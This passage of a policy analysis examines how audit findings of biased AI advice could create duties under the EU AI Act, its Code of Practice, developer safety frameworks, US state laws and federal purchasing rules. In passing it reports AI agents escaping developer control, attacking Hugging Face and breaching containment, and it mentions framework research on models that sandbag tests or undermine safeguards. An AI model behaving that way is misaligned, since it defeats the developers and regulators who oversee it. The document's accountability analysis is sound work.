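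A skewed salary estimate would be much harder to bring under the ban. The Commission generally excludes false information that a chatbot produces incidentally, if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards. A developer would say that this exclusion covers wrong salaries. An auditor could answer that errors are not incidental if they always favor the same kind of job. The exclusion is also weaker in sensitive contexts such as education, which might include advice on what to study. Once auditors had told the developer about the lean, the developer could no longer easily claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

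Even so, the harm would probably not be large enough. The number of people affected matters, but the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case, so small losses spread over millions of people would not qualify. A student who spent years on the wrong degree might have suffered significant harm, but an authority would have to show a plausible link between that choice and the chatbot's answers. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because it carries the Act's highest fines. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could take a broader view.

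A lean in medical advice would have a better chance of counting as a systemic risk. If a chatbot consistently told people with serious symptoms to wait instead of seeking urgent care, the harm could be severe and much easier to trace to the advice.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act do not change this. They left the rules on prohibited practices and general-purpose models generally as they were, according to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The new bans concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). These bans took effect on 2 December, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

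### Military and national-security advice

The AI Act does not cover AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on purpose, so it also applies to a system that a private company builds for an army. An advisor made only for a defence ministry could recommend escalation in every crisis without breaking the Act.

Many models serve both civilian and military customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Act covers a system sold for both, but armed forces remain free to use it for military purposes. The developer of a public chatbot therefore keeps its duties even if the military also uses it. The Act also covers police use, as well as civilian or humanitarian use of a system that an army once used.

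Audits of escalation might still have a limited role, because the exclusion refers to AI systems, while the systemic-risk duties apply to models. If a general-purpose model leaned toward escalation when civilian officials asked it about a border dispute, its developer might have to consider this as a risk to public security. This is an inference, and the developer could answer that any serious harm would come from military decisions, which the EU chose not to regulate here.

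### A verdict on each category

In the table, "likely" means the AI Office or a court would probably accept the argument. "Arguable" means either side could win, and "unlikely" means the wording or the evidence is an obstacle to the argument.

| Category | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation: unintended lean | Unlikely | Nobody plans the distortion or targets anyone |
| Harmful manipulation: deliberate lean in a widely used model | Likely | Strategy, target and scale are all present |
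| Loss of control: everyday advice | Unlikely | The developer can still correct the model |
| Loss of control: advice on overseeing AI | Arguable | The lean could weaken control over later models |
| Democratic processes: voting advice | Arguable | A regulator has measured the lean, but specificity is in doubt |
| Economic security: careers and automation advice | Arguable, but weaker | The term is vague and nobody has measured the effect |
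| Concentration of power | Unlikely | The chain from advice to power is too long |
| Source of risk under Appendix 1.3.2 | Likely | The list includes misinformation and unreliability |
| Article 5(1)(a): careers advice | Unlikely | Harm to each person is probably too small or too hard to trace |
| Article 5(1)(a): dangerous health advice | Arguable | Harm can be severe and easier to trace |
| Advice from exclusively military systems | Unlikely | The Act excludes them |

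An auditor who wanted to test the law would do better to start with voting advice than with careers advice. The auditor could measure voting advice against each user's own answers, and both the Act's recitals and the code mention democratic processes. If the AI Office accepted that case, it would also have accepted that an unintended lean can be part of a systemic risk, which would make the argument about careers easier.

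For now, uncertainty about whether a lean counts as a systemic risk favors developers, because they draw up the first list of systemic risks themselves and can leave out an arguable one in good faith. The AI Office could change this without new legislation by issuing guidance on leans, since developers that have signed the code must read it together with the Office's guidance.

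## By what steps could a finding create a duty under EU rules?

Even if the AI Office accepted that a lean in salary advice was part of a systemic risk, a published finding would create no duty by itself, because someone would have to act on it. The developer might do so to keep the promises it made by signing the Code of Practice. Otherwise, the European Commission could use its powers to enforce the AI Act. Either route can end with a model leaving the market, but an audit could most easily lead to a smaller duty to answer a formal question. No public case has dealt with a lean by either route, so everything here about how the rules would apply to one is inferred from their wording.

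### Reassessment under the Code of Practice

Under Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that has signed the code starts by listing the risks its model could pose. It must take into account relevant information about the model and similar models, and what it learns from sources such as literature reviews. A university's paper could therefore lead a developer to list a risk without any official's involvement, although the developer judges whether the paper is relevant.

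Information from certain official sources is harder for a developer to overlook. The measure lists the AI Office, the scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. They can write to the developer or publish the information. The wording doesn't limit endorsement to government bodies, so the AI Office could presumably endorse a university observatory that repeated the salary test at every release. This would take little effort and would give academic findings official weight.

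A developer can take a finding into account and still reject it. But its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office when it releases a model, must describe how it identified risks. The office could see that the lean was missing and ask why. If the developer lists the lean as a systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how harm could occur, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

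Measure 7.6 covers findings about a model already on the market. The developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new facts have materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include a material change in the model's propensities and a development suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

The evidence an auditor needs would depend on whether the model had changed since release. If an update widened the model's salary gap from 5 points to 10, a recurring audit could show that a propensity had changed. If the gap had been 7.5 points since release, the auditor would have to argue that the developer's assessment was wrong from the start because it missed the lean, and a single good test could support that argument.

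The code does not define "materially", and it requires developers to finish the update only within a "reasonable amount of time". They must still send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a more capable model will follow within a month. For each update, the developer has to repeat the full process of identifying, analysing and judging the risks.

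Each Model Report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case would no longer hold. The occurrence of any of them is a ground for an update. A developer could include the condition that an independent test finds a salary gap above 3 points. The developer would then have accepted the audit result as a trigger in advance, leaving less to argue about afterwards. The AI Office could suggest such a condition in its talks with developers.

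A developer's safety framework sets out how it handles risks across all its models. Measure 1.3 requires the developer to review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate. A material change in a model's propensities can be such a ground. If the framework had no method for setting a limit on leans, the developer could add one during the review.

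A finding would lead to a change in the product only under Measure 4.2. A developer may keep a model on the market only if it has judged the risks acceptable, using a limit it chose itself. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. For inflated salary estimates, having the chatbot look up official wages would probably be enough, and a recall would be grossly disproportionate.

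The auditor might never learn the outcome. The AI Office receives the updated report almost without redactions, but the developer only has to publish a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Developers that have not signed

None of these measures binds a developer that did not sign the code. The most prominent non-signatory in May 2026 was Meta, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Act still requires such a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the developer may choose another adequate way to do so. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the same choice between signing the code and complying with its chapters by other means. An auditor could not cite Measure 7.6 against Meta but could argue that no method is adequate if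 it ignores new evidence.

Christoph reports that, under its guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in signatories, while other developers should expect more requests for information. A signatory therefore gets lighter scrutiny in exchange for specific promises that an auditor can quote.

Signing the code does not make those promises legally binding, however. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act but not the code. To fine a signatory that ignored Measure 7.6, the Commission would have to show that the developer had also breached the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 of the Act. The developer's failure to follow its chosen method would be good evidence of that.

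### Why a lean is probably not a serious incident

Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the code sets short deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

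An audit finding is a statistic about many answers, so it is not an incident, which is an event that caused harm. Even if the auditor found a student who chose the wrong degree because of an inflated salary estimate, the student's lost earnings would not be harm to health and probably would not be harm to property.

Other leans could come closer to creating a duty. A clinic might breach equality law by using a model that favored doctors with certain kinds of names. If a chatbot tended to tell people with serious symptoms to wait, and one of them died, the developer would have to report the death. An earlier audit would then be useful, because the developer must analyze the root cause and report related patterns its monitoring has detected.

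The code also covers near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers must consider near misses when they list risks, and these can be grounds for updating the Model Report. An audit finding that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a test account might qualify as a near miss, but a finding about salary estimates would not.

Incident reporting has gaps even for events more dramatic than a lean. OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but developers may not have to report similar incidents in future, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026). The EU rules also do not require an independent investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A developer that reported an incident involving a lean could therefore investigate the cause itself.

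### From a qualified alert to a fine

Under the European Union's *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. The Commission can first question a developer, then evaluate its model, and then require it to take measures. It can also fine developers that break the rules or refuse to cooperate.

The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to use these powers by sending a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It must describe the facts and explain its reasons. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's 60 members, which is 31 votes. Because the rule counts members rather than votes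 cast, an abstention would presumably have the same effect as a vote against.

An alert does not oblige the Commission to investigate. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Commission can also act without an alert.

The AI Office's simplest power is to request information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it ask for the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. It may also send a request on the panel's behalf. The AI Office could ask a developer whether it tests for leans, what it found and why it left leans out of its risk assessment. The developer would have to answer, and the AI Office would not first have to prove that anyone had been harmed, so a duty to answer is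 the most attainable result of an audit.

The European Commission's next power, under Article 92 of the AI Act, is to evaluate the model. It can do this if the developer's information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

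The experts would hardly need special access for a salary test, but a formal evaluation would still be necessary. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A university's audit cannot replace that evaluation, however good it is. The Commission would have to repeat the test, although it could appoint the same researchers if they met its criteria for expertise and independence.

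Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. The article does not mention Article 55, so the Commission cannot use this power to order a better systemic-risk assessment. Instead, the Commission would have to complete an evaluation and require the developer to reduce the risk, or fine the developer for breaching Article 55.

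The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 does not explicitly require an evaluation first, but any such measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and a recall over salary estimates would not meet that standard.

The Act calls all of these measures requests, but the European Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 does not include one.

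A fine requires intent or negligence. A developer that did not know its AI advisor leaned could argue that it was not negligent, though the Commission might reply that it should have checked. That defence is much weaker once an auditor has sent the developer a careful finding, so a finding can have some legal effect even if no authority responds to it at the time.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

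### Complaints from the public and other companies

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three complaint channels that the AI Office opened in August 2026. Anyone can use the public complaint tool, but it covers AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), while the systemic-risk duties apply to the underlying models. A university could therefore complain that a chatbot uses banned manipulative techniques, but the tool does not seem designed for a complaint that a developer failed to assess how its model leans.

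Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel for reporting breaches to the AI Office. It covers Articles 53 to 55, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, and so includes the systemic-risk duties. A careers service whose chatbot runs on a leading model could submit the salary finding as evidence. Article 89 of the Act would require it to set out the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why it believed the developer had broken them. The service might hesitate to accuse its own supplier, although the AI Office has promised to treat the information confidentially.

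The third channel is for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. An employee who knew that internal tests had found a lean, and that managers had left it out of the Model Report, could provide evidence that no outside audit could.

National authorities that supervise AI products can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if their own work requires it. An authority that had tested chatbots' voting advice, as the Dutch data protection regulator did, could ask the Commission to examine the underlying models.

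The Commission does not have to open a case in response to a national authority's request or a complaint. A university without a partner company could still write to the AI Office informally or send its results to members of the scientific panel, which may gather information on its own initiative.

### Chatbots built on a developer's own model

The 2026 amendments give the AI Office power over these chatbots. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, and the amended *Article 75* makes the office "exclusively competent" to enforce the Act for certain AI systems. According to the European Commission, these include systems from the same company as their underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines.

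ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on their developers' own models, so the AI Office now supervises both the product and the model. An auditor can therefore take findings from the consumer product and the API to the same authority. National authorities generally remain responsible for products that other companies build on these models, such as the careers service's chatbot.

The amendments changed who enforces the rules for these chatbots but did not add a duty to give balanced advice. Users must be told that they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans certain manipulative techniques, but the ban probably does not cover an unintended lean in careers advice. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will cover some software used in hiring and education, but standalone systems of this kind have until December 2027 to comply, and the rules probably would not cover a general chatbot that answers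 careers questions.

The systemic-risk duties therefore remain the better legal basis. Under the code, a developer that offers its own chatbot must monitor the model as part of that product, so it could not dismiss an audit just because the auditor tested the website instead of the API.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports. More than 30 companies had to explain how they followed the copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, the access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models.

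If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine, according to Euractiv. A request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

Most of the later activity concerned AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. It had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, discussed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

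The scientific panel then added its own questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

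These requests show that the AI Office can act quickly and that the panel can influence what the Office asks. But Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Commission has not announced a qualified alert, a formal evaluation, a required measure or a fine. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure that the requests lead to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

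The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the Office's formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Talks could persuade a developer to add a salary test within weeks, but they are private, and an informal promise is not binding.

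Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. Christoph writes that a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. Running the salary test costs little, but defending its results against a developer's lawyers would take staff time away from work on cyberattacks and rogue agents.

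The panel may be a better place to raise the subject. The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity. The Commission says most are academics, and one is Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their listed areas of expertise include emergent systemic risks but not labour economics.

At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on several subjects, including "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The Commission's account of the meeting does not explain "socio-technical risks", but the term could plausibly cover consistently skewed advice to millions of people. The AI Office also invited members to propose topics, so a single member could propose leans as a topic long before 31 members were ready to vote for an alert.

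### The salary finding on both routes

Suppose a university tests the newest flagship model of a developer that has signed the code. It measures a lean of 8 points toward AI jobs, compared with 5 for the previous model, and sends the result to the developer and the AI Office. Even if everyone agreed that leans fall within the rules, someone could stop the finding at each of these steps:

| Step | Who decides | How the finding could stop there |
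|---|---|---|
| Listing the risk (Measure 2.1) | Developer | It considers the study irrelevant or the effect too small |
| Updating the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | Developer | It says a lean of 8 points does not materially undermine its assessment |
| Judging the risk (Measure 4.2) | Developer | Its own limit is 10 points |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | Fewer than 31 members support it |
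| Information request (Article 91) | Commission | Staff are busy with more dangerous risks |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Commission | It accepts the developer's answers or prefers informal talks |
| Required mitigation (Article 93) | Commission | The evidence of harm is too weak for "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | It finds no intent or negligence |

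Under the code, the same company makes all three decisions, and it has a commercial reason to stop early. The AI Office can check those decisions, but only if it looks for leans when it reads the Model Report. An information request doesn't require an alert, so a finding that fails to win the 31 votes for an alert could still lead to a request.

The requirement for serious and substantiated concern would probably be the hardest to meet, because a salary test does not measure how many people made worse choices. A trial with corrected salary figures, like the one a consumer agency could run to prove injury, would help to measure this.

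Slow enforcement also helps the developer. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission fined X in December 2025, more than two years later. AI developers replace their flagship models much faster than that, so the model in the original finding might be gone before a case ended. If the university repeated the test on each successor, it could show that the lean had persisted, and the developer could not dismiss the case as concerning only a retired model.

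A negotiated commitment could avoid much of this delay. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue before it requires any measures, and the developer can use that dialogue to offer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding by a formal decision and close the case. For example, a developer might promise to run the salary test before every release, publish the result and correct any lean above 3 points. The developer would avoid a long dispute over whether it had broken the law, and the Commission would get a recurring audit with a numerical limit. But a developer has little reason to offer this unless it believes the Commission would otherwise pursue the case.

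## Could developers' frameworks, US state laws or purchasing rules make a finding binding?

A developer that offered the Commission a regular salary test would be adding to its existing public promises. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, and some also publish a model specification. US state laws now allow fines for developers that break the promises in their frameworks, and the US government has begun to include neutrality requirements in its AI contracts.

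### How a safety framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework. In a typical one, the developer names a risk, such as cyberattacks, and sets a threshold, usually a level of skill at which a model would become dangerous. The developer then tests new models against the threshold and promises to respond if one crosses it.

OpenAI went through these steps in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and kept many training and testing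 jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. By September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

A framework can therefore change what a company does, at considerable cost. An audit finding could have a similar effect if a framework set a threshold for leans, but the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not.

### Persuasion, manipulation and biased advice

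Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It sets none for persuasion or biased advice, and leaves harms that are not catastrophic to Anthropic's usage policy and its research on social effects. A separate framework, which Anthropic published to comply with California law, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control.

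The first version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion, with a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would deal with persuasion through its model specification, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

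In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. This limited objection is sound, since society also has to respond to cyberattacks, which OpenAI still tracks.

Restoring the old category would not have covered leans, though, because it measured how persuasive a model could be. A lean would also be unlikely to meet the five criteria OpenAI now uses to decide what to track. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If skewed careers advice cost each affected person $5,000, it would have to mislead 40 million people to cause $200 billion in damage. Even then, the harm would build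 up slowly and the developer could correct the model, so the lean would fail the last criterion.

OpenAI's public commitments now cover manipulation again. In May 2026, partly to meet the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation, as the code requires. It does not replace the earlier document, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach.

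OpenAI's new framework may define harm too narrowly to cover an AI advisor's lean. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, and skewed advice spread over millions of conversations is not a single incident.

Google DeepMind has gone furthest on manipulation. It introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably add harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially.

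The framework treats manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone uses the model's skill to cause harm. That does not cover a lean that nobody intended, even though the word "systematically" sounds like it describes one. A model could also mislead users who trust its figures without being good at persuasion.

Google DeepMind's research is closer to what an audit needs. An experiment published in March 2026 measured how well models manipulate people and how often they try to (Google DeepMind, 2026). Participants stated their attitudes before and after one of three randomly assigned conditions: no AI, explicit steering by a model, or non-explicit steering by a model. An audit of a lean could use this design and add a condition in which the model has no instruction to steer anyone. It would then show how far the lean changes people's views, which nobody has yet measured.

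### Who judges, and who must answer

All three frameworks consider propensities, but mainly in connection with models that might escape human control. OpenAI studies whether models tend to hide their abilities in tests or undermine safeguards. Google DeepMind considers propensities when it decides whether the risk from a misaligned model is acceptable. Anthropic recommends that developers make the case that their models will not sabotage anything important, partly by showing that the models lack a propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". An auditor could cite that recommendation, but an accidental lean in salary estimates is weak evidence of a propensity to sabotage.

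The focus on capability also affects when developers test. OpenAI's framework covers a minor update if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google DeepMind likewise reassesses later versions of a model if they are materially more capable. Under either framework, an update that doubled a model's lean but left its capabilities unchanged would normally require no new assessment, whereas a recurring audit would catch the change.

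Each company also judges its own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's leaders decide with advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgment.

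Outside researchers have a limited role in the developers' frameworks. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a risk report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the policy does not require Anthropic to answer them. OpenAI arranges outside tests when it thinks a model warrants them and suitable testers are available. Google DeepMind says it takes relevant external research into account when it identifies risks. None of the three frameworks would entitle a university to a reply if it sent the developer an uninvited finding about careers advice.

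A framework could include leans without much redesign. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, lists bias and poor reliability among the propensities developers consider, and economic security among the risks they review. METR does not present the template as its recommendation, but a developer that adopted it would have a place to record a lean and would have to explain any decision to exclude the risk.

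### What model specifications promise

Model specifications are much more relevant, because they describe how a model should treat the people it advises. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to take an objective point of view by default and never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by omitting relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not pursue hidden agendas and should be no more confident in its beliefs than the evidence supports. It also warns that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society as a whole.

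An accidental lean is not obviously an "agenda", so an auditor should rely on the more concrete promises. Inflated salary estimates conflict with the promise of well-calibrated beliefs. Selective emphasis needs a different test. The auditor could write a fact sheet about an AI degree with ten points in favor and ten against, ask the model to summarise it for a student, and count the points that survive. The auditor would then repeat the test with a nursing degree and equally strong points. Suppose the summaries keep 80% of the favorable points and 60% of the unfavorable ones for AI, but 70% of each for nursing. The departure from even treatment is:

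(80 − 60) − (70 − 70) = 20 percentage points

An auditor can run this test without deciding which degree is better, because the auditor controls the facts. The auditor would still have to show that the two sets of points were equally strong, perhaps by having people rate them with the degree names hidden.

Anthropic's constitution also says that the company's interests should get no special weight when Claude advises people. An auditor could check this by describing two AI products with the same price and features, swapping the brand names, and seeing whether Claude still recommends the same brand.

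Developers already measure some departures from their own frameworks. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of political bias. OpenAI chose the questions, defined bias and used its own model as the grader, so the figure needs independent confirmation. But the work shows that a developer can measure how well it keeps a general promise of objectivity and track the result from one model to the next.

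A developer's specification of how its models should behave has little legal force by itself. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec, so proving that a model departs from it would do little to embarrass the company. Consumer law may treat a developer's promise to follow its specification as advertising, but the new state laws on advanced AI apply to safety frameworks, not to these specifications.

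### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, a step that was previously voluntary. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, listed public accountability for these commitments among the bill's main requirements.

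A lean does not come close to the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
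- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Careers advice meets no part of this test. Skewed medical advice might contribute to more than 50 deaths, but they would be spread over many separate conversations and involve none of the listed conduct. A war could kill far more people in one incident, but when a model advises a minister to escalate, a human still makes the decision, and the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

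New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature amended the act to follow California's approach closely, including its focus on catastrophic harm, so the act offers an auditor of everyday advice little more than SB 53 does.

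Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California has no such requirement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement there will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

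The Illinois audits will create regular work for private auditors, some of whom could also learn to test for leans. But if the auditors check whether a developer follows its framework, they will have no reason to examine careers advice that the framework never mentions.

If a developer added a salary test to its framework and then skipped the test or misreported the result, California could argue that the developer had broken its own framework. The developer could argue that SB 53 defines a framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks, so a promise about salaries in the same document is not legally part of the framework. No court has decided this point.

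The penalty would also be small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Under the consumer law that California is using against OpenAI, 400 violations at $2,500 each would add up to the same sum. A developer could therefore pay far more for falsely advertising impartial advice than for breaking a promise in its safety framework.

### Escaping a duty by promising less

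The state laws require a framework to cover certain subjects, but developers largely set their own thresholds and responses. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expected to fail a salary test could therefore remove the test from its framework before the next audit.

Developers have already weakened or removed commitments, though not to avoid an audit of leans. OpenAI's decision on persuasion is one example. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others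 carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

That argument has some force for a long pause in training, but very little for a salary test that costs about as much as a dinner for two and delays nothing. A developer that refused to promise such a test could not reasonably blame its competitors.

Companies can also keep their stronger promises out of the documents that state law enforces. Anthropic has one policy on catastrophic risk and a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements, while its Frontier Governance Framework deals with specific legal obligations. There is a good reason to separate them, since a company may be more willing to set ambitious goals if it won't be fined for missing one. But it means a voluntary promise about leans would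 probably go in the document with less legal force.

A legislature could close this gap with a short law requiring every chatbot above a certain size to undergo the same published test each year. The law would not have to call a lean catastrophic or rely on developers to volunteer a test. Until such a law passes, a large customer can get much the same result by requiring the test in its contracts.

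### The US order on "woke AI"

The closest thing to a binding standard for leans is an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
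- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order requires agencies to put these principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a supplier breaks them and does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model. A finding with that consequence would be fully binding, because the supplier would have to correct the model or pay.

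Guidance issued in December 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, requires agencies to obtain basic documents about a model, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of its training and limits. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. They can ask for more, including the results of the supplier's own tests for bias. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's hidden instructions, specification or test results. A model specification that has little force elsewhere could therefore become evidence in a contract dispute.

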